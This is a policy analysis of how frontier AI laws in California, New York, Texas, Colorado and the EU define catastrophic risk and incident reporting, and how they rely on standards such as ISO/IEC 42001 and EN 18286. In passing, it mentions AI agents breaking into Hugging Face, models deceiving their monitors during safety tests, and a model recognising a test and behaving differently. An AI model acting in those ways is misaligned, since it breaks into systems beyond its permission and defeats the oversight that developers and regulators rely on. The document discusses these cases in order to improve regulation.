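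Supporters of SB 53 mostly value its disclosure requirements. In a letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". It argued that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work and tell the public less about it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Jessica Newman, who also worked on the Berkeley risk profile, said the bill would produce public information that helps reveal threats in time.

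If the frameworks are mainly meant for disclosure, a gap in the definition does them limited damage, because a company can always discuss more risks than the law requires. For incident reports, however, the definition determines whether a company has to tell the state anything. California's legislature wanted these reports to alert the government when dangerous capabilities emerge, but most of the incident rules apply only after someone has been hurt or the damage has passed $1 billion. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of early warning the legislature wanted. OpenAI made it public anyway, but another company might not disclose a similar incident.

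The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the bill to state clearly what whistleblowers could report, because people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". They also asked for more flexibility on the 15-day deadline, since a company may not know all the facts by then. They objected that the bill's focus on large companies would miss small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

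A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents if it trains a frontier model, but in all three states the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. Newsom objected that SB 1047 left out small but dangerous models, and the same objection applies to the law he signed.

The exclusion for evaluations would already keep a wider definition from overwhelming officials with reports from safety tests. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 safety tests a month and its models try to deceive their monitors in 0.5% of them. Without the exclusion, the developer might have to file 250 reports a month, and officials could easily overlook the one that mattered. The requirement that someone be hurt goes much further, because it also excludes incidents outside such tests that officials would want to know about.

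Legislators can use different definitions for different duties. Reporting is a light burden on a company, especially if the state keeps the report confidential, as California does. A law could therefore require reports of any serious loss of control and keep the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion for its heavier duties. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). New York may not need a new statute, because its act lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could try to use that power to require reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt, though a developer might challenge a rule that went beyond the act's definition.

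## Ways a law can use a standard

California, New York and Illinois wrote their own definition of catastrophic risk, but California's SB 53 refers to standards in several places, and other laws rely on them much more heavily. A legislature can connect a law to a standard in six ways. The choice affects whether companies have to follow the standard, who controls later changes to it, and what a regulator must prove against a company that follows it and still takes too much risk.

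### Incorporation by reference

A legislature or agency can make a standard binding by naming it in a rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for medical device makers with ISO 13485, a quality management standard. The example is relevant to AI because ISO 13485, like the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its work rather than how well its product must perform.

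FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) made the 2016 edition of the standard binding from 2 February 2026. FDA had compared that edition with its own regulation, which it had not significantly revised since 1996, and found the two "substantially similar". It published a proposal in February 2022, consulted an advisory committee and took public comments for three months. It also added requirements of its own so that the standard would not conflict with the rest of American device law. FDA expects the change to save more than $500 million a year, because companies that also sell abroad will no longer have to satisfy two similar sets of rules.

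FDA's rule refers to a fixed edition. If ISO revises the standard, FDA will have to assess the new text and decide whether to amend the rule, as the consultancy NAMSA points out. Until FDA amends it, American law requires the old edition, even if other countries have adopted the new one. An article on JD Supra suggests that FDA may find it easier to update a reference than to rewrite a regulation.

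A law can avoid this problem by referring to whatever edition is current, but then the legislature adopts changes it has never seen. Suppose a state required developers to use the current edition of a testing standard, and the committee cut the number of attempts per problem from five to one. In the earlier laboratory test, the model's expected score would fall from 67% to 20%, from above the legal threshold to below it. Legislators would not have voted on the change, and voters could not remove the committee's members. Critics therefore object that this kind of reference hands lawmaking to a private body.

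The objection is strongest when the standard is compulsory and sets the level of safety, and weaker when the standard only defines terms or companies can comply in another way. A legislature could also let each new edition take effect automatically unless a named agency objects within, say, 90 days. That would keep a public official responsible for the change, provided the agency had staff who could read the new edition in time.

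### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Companies can comply with EU law without following a harmonised standard, but if they follow one, the authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, since a public authority that disagrees must show that the company does not comply.

A standard has this effect only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) divides the route to citation into six steps. EN 18286, a quality management standard for companies that provide AI systems, has completed all six. It was the first standard published in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

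1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that specifies which legal requirements they should cover. It adopted its first request for the AI Act in May 2023 and later amended it. The bodies usually accept a request even if they doubt that they can meet the deadline.
2. Experts in JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN-CENELEC, write a draft. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. Commission officials attend meetings and point out problems but do not take part in the drafting.
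3. National standards bodies collect comments in a public enquiry, which began for EN 18286 on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026). Countries often ask for opposite changes. The experts may settle a dispute by deleting the controversial passage, and the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested.
4. The national bodies vote on the revised text. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 11 June 2026 as the closing date for EN 18286. If they reject a draft, it can go back for more work and another vote.
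5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, as they did with EN 18286 in July 2026.
6. The Commission checks the published text against its request and the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, and an annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the Act. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* concerns high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and medical care. Its ten subjects include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not the systemic risks of general-purpose models. EN 18286 therefore doesn't help a frontier developer prove that it has kept those risks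 acceptable. The Commission could request standards for general-purpose models later.

Such standards might still not settle the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", and the standards should explain how to make that judgement. Pouget and colleagues compare this with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million. They think AI experts are unlikely to agree on similar numbers, because the systems are too varied and nobody has decades of experience with them. A standard could instead specify who should make the judgement and what evidence they need. A company that followed such a standard and reached a lenient conclusion could claim the presumption, and the authority would have to gather the evidence against it.

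### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has one for users of NIST's generative AI profile. The act prohibits a short list of deliberate misuses, such as developing an AI system in order to encourage suicide or crime.

If the Texas attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days after written notice to correct it, document the correction and change its internal policies. If it does not, the state can sue for up to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers incurable, and more if a violation continues. The company can then try to use the safe harbour in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, under which a defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation in one of several ways, including red-team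 testing. An internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

Lawyers already disagree about when following a recognised framework gives a company a defence under the Texas AI act. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* treats substantial compliance as enough. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower defence, for a company that follows a framework and also finds the violation through its own risk review. The wording of the act supports the narrower reading, because the reference to NIST comes under the words "discovers a violation". If the attorney general found a violation that a company had missed, substantial compliance with the NIST framework would protect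 the company on Greenberg Traurig's reading but not on the narrower one.

Even with clearer grammar, a court would struggle to decide whether a company "substantially complies" with a profile that each organisation fits to its own goals. Because the reference is to the latest version, a company could also lose its protection when NIST revises the profile.

The Texas safe harbour matters little for catastrophic risk because the prohibitions depend on intent. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of helping terrorists would probably not have broken any of them. A developer has a separate defence if someone else uses its system for a prohibited purpose.

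Colorado has repealed its version. Its 2024 AI act required companies that used AI for decisions in areas such as employment and lending to take reasonable care. They could demonstrate this by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). LawFuel mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as another model for these programmes. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May 2026.

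The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and does not mention NIST or ISO. It requires notices to consumers, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance for human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the legislature removed the duty of care and the compulsory risk programmes along with the defences. If a company had built a NIST programme to protect itself under the old act, the new one would give it no such protection. The programme might still be useful evidence in an ordinary negligence case, but a judge would decide how much weight to give it.

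### SB 53's duty to describe the use of standards

California requires a large developer's published safety framework to describe how the company "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices, according to the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces. The act does not name a standard or specify how much of one a company should use. California does not require companies to follow a standard and gives no legal protection to those that do.

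*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) summarises this as a duty to describe how developers incorporate standards. The law's wording is weaker, because a company could describe its approach by explaining that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to use it. If the company left the subject out, the attorney general could seek a penalty for an incomplete framework.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

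SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, so the force of a standard under the law depends on how the company words its framework. If a developer promises to "maintain certification under ISO/IEC 42001" and lets the certificate lapse, the attorney general can cite the broken commitment. OpenAI's phrase "informed by" makes no such commitment, so the duty may result in a list of documents that the company has not promised to follow.

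Standards also have a role in updating SB 53. The act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer determine which companies it covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider widely accepted standards and any similar thresholds in international standards or federal law. The department has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk, so even if INCITS agreed on a measure of dangerous capability, the department would not have to consider using it there. A recommendation would take effect only if the legislature made it law.

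### Recognition of equivalent federal rules

SB 53 also lets California accept a federal rule in place of its own rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if the document's reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

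A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the office. Following the federal document then counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and failing to follow it violates California law. The developer can later withdraw its declaration. If the federal requirements become too weak, the office must cancel the designation.

Tran calls this "cooperative AI federalism". Its most unusual feature is that California can designate voluntary federal guidance as an alternative to its own rules. A federal agency normally cannot penalise a company for ignoring such guidance, but California could penalise a company that chose to follow it instead of the state's rules and then failed to do so, which would make the guidance enforceable without any action by Congress.

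The clause covers only incident reporting, so it is narrower than the phrase suggests. It does not allow a federal document to replace a developer's duty to publish a safety framework and describe its capability thresholds. Not every federal scheme for frontier AI would qualify, either. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government review, up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and without direct enforcement. The lack of enforcement would not rule it out in California, but the scheme would not qualify because it is a review before release, not a system for reporting incidents.

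The office's hardest decision would be what counts as equivalent. A federal agency might require reports within 72 hours, against California's normal 15 days, but only for cyberattacks. Its rule would have a stricter deadline but narrower coverage, since it would not cover a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone. The office could reasonably refuse to designate it. Even an otherwise equivalent federal rule might leave California with less information, because it need not require companies to report to the state. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could omit incidents that companies had reported only to the federal government.

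### FDA's recognition of all or part of a standard

FDA made ISO 13485 compulsory, but it treats many other standards as optional ways to satisfy part of its review of a new device. FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) sets out the procedure for recognising these standards. Anyone can ask the agency to recognise a standard, and FDA must decide within 60 days. It considers whether the content is scientifically sound and whether the body that wrote the standard was open to interested parties, balanced different interests and allowed appeals.

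FDA can recognise all of a standard, part of it or none. If it recognises only part, it lists the clauses it does not accept and explains why. A manufacturer can then submit a "declaration of conformity" to the recognised parts as evidence, according to FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. The manufacturer can also use a different method and justify it.

When a standards body publishes a new edition, the FDA decides whether to recognise it and may accept both editions during a transition period. If the change affects an urgent public health problem, the agency can shorten or omit that period. It can also withdraw recognition from a standard that is no longer suitable. A public agency therefore controls each change without needing a new statute or having to fully rewrite its regulations.

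An AI regulator could use partial recognition to accept the useful parts of a standard and reject the weak ones. For example, it could accept a testing standard's rules on scoring refusals but reject a clause that allowed only one attempt per problem. The regulator would have to explain its decision, and developers could respond with evidence.

The FDA model depends on an expert agency with power over companies. Manufacturers must get the FDA's permission before selling many kinds of device, so they benefit from a standard that makes the review easier. No US agency has similar power over frontier models, and the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. A state could recognise standards for a narrower purpose, such as deciding which audit methods it will accept, but companies would have less reason to co-operate.

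The agency also has to decide how far to trust a declaration. Under older FDA guidance, a declaration usually made it unnecessary to review the test data. That is reasonable for the electrical safety of a heart monitor, because another laboratory can repeat the measurement. A frontier model may recognise a test and behave differently, so a regulator would also want to see the transcripts.

### ISO/IEC 42001 under each device

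In the earlier biological example, South's model adds a one in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. South accepts a chance of up to one in 1,000, so it releases the model. Suppose South also holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a legislature has written a frontier AI law around that standard. The table applies each device to South.

| Device | Role of ISO/IEC 42001 in the law | What a regulator could enforce against South |
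|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Every developer must meet the 2023 edition | Proper audits, records and assigned responsibilities, but not a stricter limit on risk |
| Presumption of conformity | A developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers | A separate duty to keep risk acceptable, if the regulator can prove that South's limit is too loose |
| Safe harbour | A developer that follows it is not liable | Nothing, unless South has departed substantially from the standard |
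| Duty to disclose | Each developer describes how it uses the standard | South's own published promises and the truth of its statements |
| Recognition of equivalent rules | Following it replaces the duty to publish a safety framework | The standard's management requirements, but no longer the publication of South's thresholds |
| Partial recognition by an agency | The agency accepts the clauses on audits and records but not the developer's freedom to choose its own risk criteria | The agency's own limit on risk, if the statute lets it set one |

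The safe harbour would be the worst choice for the public, because South could use its certificate as a defence after an attack. A legislature could limit the damage by protecting developers only from penalties for poor record-keeping or management, while leaving them liable for unreasonable risks.

The effect of a presumption of conformity would depend largely on which legal duties the standard covered. If ISO/IEC 42001 counted only towards the duty to have a management system, it would not help South prove that its risk was acceptable. If it also counted towards the duty to show acceptable risk, the regulator would first have to overcome the presumption. The European Commission has avoided this problem for now. It concluded that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and requested the standard that became EN 18286.

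The row on equivalent rules goes beyond what SB 53 permits. California could not accept ISO/IEC 42001 under the law's current clause because it is neither a federal document nor a standard for reporting incidents. Even under a broader clause, a careful official could refuse to treat ISO/IEC 42001 as equivalent to a safety framework because the standard contains no capability thresholds.

Incorporation would work better if the agency added its own requirements, as FDA did with ISO 13485. Suppose an AI agency with the necessary powers made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory and set a maximum added risk of one in 5,000 a year. South's model, at one in 2,000, would be over the limit, and South would have to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. The agency could set the same limit under partial recognition. In both cases, inspectors could use South's records to check how it had arrived at its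 estimate. They would still have to question the estimate itself, since South could get under the limit on paper by assuming that fewer people will attempt an attack.

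## How quickly standards and statutory definitions can be changed

An agency that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory and added its own limit on risk would have to keep both up to date as models improved. A committee would decide when to revise the standard, and the agency or the legislature would decide when to revise the limit, but AI developers have recently been moving faster than any of these bodies.

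### The ISO/IEC timetable

If an ISO/IEC standard goes through every stage, the votes and comment periods alone take at least 38 weeks. Drafting and revision can take up the rest of the 36 months that the rules normally allow. The project on testing generative systems, ISO/IEC 42119-8, began in September 2025, so it has until September 2028, or September 2029 with an extension.

The committee reviews a published standard at least every five years and decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If it waited five years and then took three to write a revision, companies would be using the original text for eight years. The committee can start earlier if its members agree the text is out of date.

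Some standards are still useful after eight years. ISO 31000 dates from 2018, and its advice to choose risk criteria before analysing a risk is still sound because it doesn't depend on what any model can do. But a standard that named a particular benchmark could be useless within a year, because frontier models saturate benchmarks quickly.

### Europe's missed deadlines

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

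In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and publish it. The committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing at once. A first edition could therefore contain errors that commenters had already pointed out. Critics also say the shortcut weakened consensus.

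Legislators meanwhile postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. According to the text that Parliament approved in June 2026, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards were delayed and member states had been slow to set up their own authorities and assessment systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties on high-risk AI built into products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

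Any legislature that plans to rely on standards that do not exist yet risks a similar delay. The AI Act set dates for its duties before anyone knew when the standards would be ready, and when the standards were late, the duties that depended on them were delayed too. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. They did not depend on a harmonised standard, and the code of practice was ready a few weeks earlier.

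### The first standard and the remaining drafts

EN 18286, the first standard to emerge, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies that provide high-risk systems. These companies need written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and must give managers and staff clear responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard in July 2026 after a formal vote, without using the shortcut. The Commission cited it that October through a decision on high-risk systems, as Digital Policy Alert records.

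Danish Standards points out that companies can use the new European standards whatever their level of risk. A frontier developer could therefore organise its safety work around EN 18286, though this would not give it a presumption of conformity with the rules on systemic risk.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is more relevant to how much risk is acceptable, though it also concerns high-risk systems. It was open for public consultation until 30 July 2026 and was still under development in October. Drafts on cybersecurity, logging and terminology were at a similar stage that summer. Danish Standards expected consultations on bias and data quality to begin only in September. A 12-week consultation starting then would run into December, leaving almost no time to publish by the end of the year.

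The Commission has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission had decided to try out the code of practice first. Bertuzzi warned that companies could be without legal certainty until at least 2030, which is plausible. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation, and at that pace a standard requested in January 2027 would be cited in June 2030.

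The Commission had good reason to wait, because a standard written in 2025 would have fixed methods that companies and regulators had barely tried, and experts can revise a code without repeating the whole European procedure. But signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity, however long the standard takes.

| Document | Start and finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Commission's request in May 2023; citation in October 2026 | 41 months |
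| EU code of practice | Drafting ended in July 2025 | About nine months |
| Amendment postponing the high-risk duties | Autumn 2025 to July 2026 | Less than a year |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced in January 2025; signed in September 2025 | Just under nine months |

The EU postponed its duties in less time than the standards bodies had already spent when they missed their first deadline. This comparison makes legislatures look slightly faster than they are, because changing dates is easier than writing technical requirements, and SB 53 built on work done for SB 1047. Still, these cases give little support to the common assumption that legislation is always slower.

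### Models below California's computing threshold

A statute can also go out of date quickly. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. At the time, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year.

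Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts that stage too, so a figure that left it out could have been misleading. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

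If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer", because a company needs to have trained only one model above the threshold. Because it has more than $500 million in revenue, it must also publish a safety framework. But the framework and most of the company's other duties have to cover only its frontier models. It need not publish a transparency report when it releases a model below the threshold. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, it is also "encouraged, but not required" to report serious incidents involving such a model, even those that cause many deaths.

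The table shows how three hypothetical models from the same large company would fare in California and the EU. All three are equally capable.

| Training operations | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered if the Commission designates it |

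New York and Illinois copied California's threshold, so the second and third models would be outside their laws as well.

The method of counting adds some uncertainty. SB 53 includes the computing a developer uses to modify an earlier model. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and later trains the result further with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the latest version is covered even though no single stage reached the limit. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The definition doesn't mention the computing used to train the larger model, and the developer could argue that this computing doesn't count.

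### Why a fixed number ages in both directions

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. In Anthropic's example for its research threshold, algorithms improve threefold in a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today would take 3 × 10^26 next year and 10^26 the year after. A model with that capability would then no longer be above California's limit, though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

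At the same time, computing gets cheaper, so more companies can afford large training runs for ordinary products. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter worried about this when they urged the Commission to raise its threshold of 10^25. Kaplan's disclosure makes their request harder to grant, because if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would lose the presumption, and the Commission would have to designate them one at a time.

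The right correction depends on the threshold's purpose. The threshold should fall as algorithms improve if the law is aimed at a fixed danger, but if the law is aimed at the most advanced models, it should follow whatever the leading companies are using, which may go up or down. SB 53 has the second aim, which leaves a gap. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

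Thresholds based on computing power still have some value. backslashN thinks the news is bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities require. If only the largest models have them, a threshold of 10^26 operations may still cover the models that matter most.

### California's yearly review

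By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations on which models and companies SB 53 should cover. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider standards and federal rules, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

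These criteria favour computing power over capability tests, because a developer can estimate its computing in advance but cannot run a biology test until the model exists. The department may therefore find it easier to recommend a lower computing threshold than a different kind of threshold. A limit of 10^25 would match the EU's, and SB 53's revenue test would still spare smaller companies most of the duties.

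The department accepted public comments for this first review only until 1 June 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Kaplan published his figures in December, so no comment submitted by the deadline could have cited either. The department can still consider both, because the law requires it to assess recent developments.

If lawmakers responded to the recommendations with a bill in January 2027 and it moved as quickly as SB 53 did, the governor would sign it that September, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. California could have chosen a faster method. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, the vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The bill's authors replaced this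 power with the yearly report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

The yearly review doesn't cover the definitions that failed to include the Hugging Face break-in, so those have to be changed another way. On 18 November, about four months after the break-in, the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting and for baseline safety standards set by the state rather than the companies, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). That is quick for a government, but these are proposals, and the old definitions would still apply to a similar incident tomorrow.

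### The Commission's power over its threshold

The EU has the faster method that California rejected. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under powers in the law. It can do so to keep up with technical developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

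The Commission does not appear to have used this power, although the chairs of the safety chapter asked for a higher threshold in July 2025. The authority to act quickly is evidently not enough, because officials also need evidence about which models are dangerous and will face objections whether they raise or lower the threshold.

### How fast capabilities are improving

Whether three years is a long time depends on how much models change in it. One measure of that change is pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by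 about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

At the old rate, OpenAI's models would have improved by about 0.075 in the 41 months it took to produce EN 18286. At the new rate, they would improve by the same amount in less than six months. The interval between yearly reviews is about twice that long, and the ISO's 36 months is about six times as long.

These figures come from one company and one set of code, and the steep part of the trend covers less than a year. A fall in loss also doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous, because a model could get much better at predicting code without getting any better at helping a novice grow a virus.

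Progress looks less dramatic on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale. In a LessWrong comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that the best score on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. The rate of increase for Anthropic's own models doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to the same one-time improvement, rather than that AI agents had begun to speed up research.

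If nostalgebraist is right, legislators can plan for fast but fairly steady progress, and a yearly review may be enough. If AI research is speeding itself up, a review interval that works in 2027 could be far too long by 2028. The evidence doesn't yet show which is happening, which is a reason to let regulators act between scheduled reviews.

The speed at which rules can be changed is not always a reason to act early, either. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a premature rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while delay may leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53's disclosure duties as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. The case for waiting is strongest for requirements that would be hard to reverse. It is weaker for incident reporting, which supplies that evidence.

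### Technical specifications

ISO committees can publish shorter-lived documents with less voting. A technical specification needs the approval of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and a publicly available specification needs only a simple majority. Neither goes to the 12-week enquiry among all national bodies. The committee reviews a technical specification after three years, and a publicly available specification expires after at most six years. These formats suit test methods, which need frequent revision and which countries can try out before agreeing on a full standard.

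A national body can also submit a finished standard directly to the enquiry vote. If INCITS completes its framework for frontier AI, ANSI could propose it to ISO and the IEC by this route and avoid a second round of drafting. Other countries would have had little part in writing the text but could still vote it down.

In the EU, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a technical specification would not give a frontier developer the presumption of conformity. Under Article 41 of the 2024 act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if a standards body refuses its request for a standard or misses the deadline, and companies that follow them get the same presumption. But the Commission must request a standard first, and it has not done so for general-purpose models. A request with a short deadline would at least set a date after which the Commission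 could write the specifications itself if no standard had been delivered.

### Annexes that an agency can amend

A legislature could keep the harm thresholds in the statute and put the computing threshold and test methods in an annex, which an agency could revise after a few months' notice. The harm thresholds would rarely need revision, because the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe doesn't change when algorithms improve.

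The usual objection to letting an agency change the threshold is that unelected officials would decide which companies the law covers. An agency under political pressure could also raise the threshold until the law covered nobody. A legislature can reduce both problems by setting bounds. California could, for example, let an agency choose any threshold between 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, require it to publish its reasons, and give lawmakers 90 days to object. Companies would also need to know which threshold applies to a training run that has already begun. The simplest solution is to apply a new threshold to any model released after a set date, since the duties mostly concern testing and disclosure, which a company can still carry out late in training.

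An annex need not base its limits on computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because loss measures the result of training rather than the resources used. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. For a regulator, one difficulty is that reinforcement learning can add abilities that pretraining loss doesn't reflect. OpenAI's figures also come from its own private code, so a regulator would need a secret test set that works with every company's models.

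### Expiry dates and emergency powers

An expiry date forces a legislature to revisit a definition. If the computing threshold in SB 53 lapsed after two years, lawmakers could not ignore the department's report. But if they failed to agree in time, the state would have no threshold and perhaps no enforceable law. Companies that disliked the law would therefore have a reason to obstruct the threshold's renewal.

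A safer design sets a default, such as a threshold that falls by two-thirds each year, from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25 and then 1.1 × 10^25, unless the legislature chooses another number. Companies that found this too strict would have to argue for a change, and their evidence about how much computing their models use would be public. But after a few years the default would cover many harmless models, so it would work best for light duties such as reporting incidents.

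Even an annual adjustment would be too slow for a model that turned out to be dangerous the week after its release. California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials could then act without waiting for a new threshold, but the legislature would have to define an emergency clearly enough for a court to review the order and broadly enough to include dangers nobody has listed.

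## Who writes the standards and who can read or challenge them

The experts who write AI standards answer mainly to the national standards bodies that appoint them and the employers that pay them, whereas a governor who ordered an emergency shutdown would have to defend it in court and to the voters. In Europe, outsiders often can't find out who employs these experts. In 2025 a campaign group complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions.

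### How experts get a seat and a vote

An expert who wants to work on an AI standard normally joins a national committee, which in some countries charges a fee. The national standards body can then appoint the expert to a working group of SC 42 or of JTC 21, the European committee. The work is unpaid, so it is easiest for people whose employers give them the time and cover their travel.

Experts draft the text, but each participating country in SC 42 has one vote on it, so a company gains no votes by sending more people to a working group. A multinational can still try to influence several countries' votes by joining their national committees through its local subsidiaries.

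A standard passes the final vote at CEN and CENELEC if at least 55% of the national bodies that vote are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. EUbusiness describes an amendment under which only bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area make the key decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. Germany and France together have about a third of the population of those countries, so they could block a draft with the support of one mid-sized country such as the Netherlands.

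Organisations vote in the American committee at INCITS. ANSI's balance rules normally stop any one interest group, such as producers, from making up a majority of a committee, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. If INCITS treats its frontier AI project as a safety standard, developers will have a smaller share of the vote.

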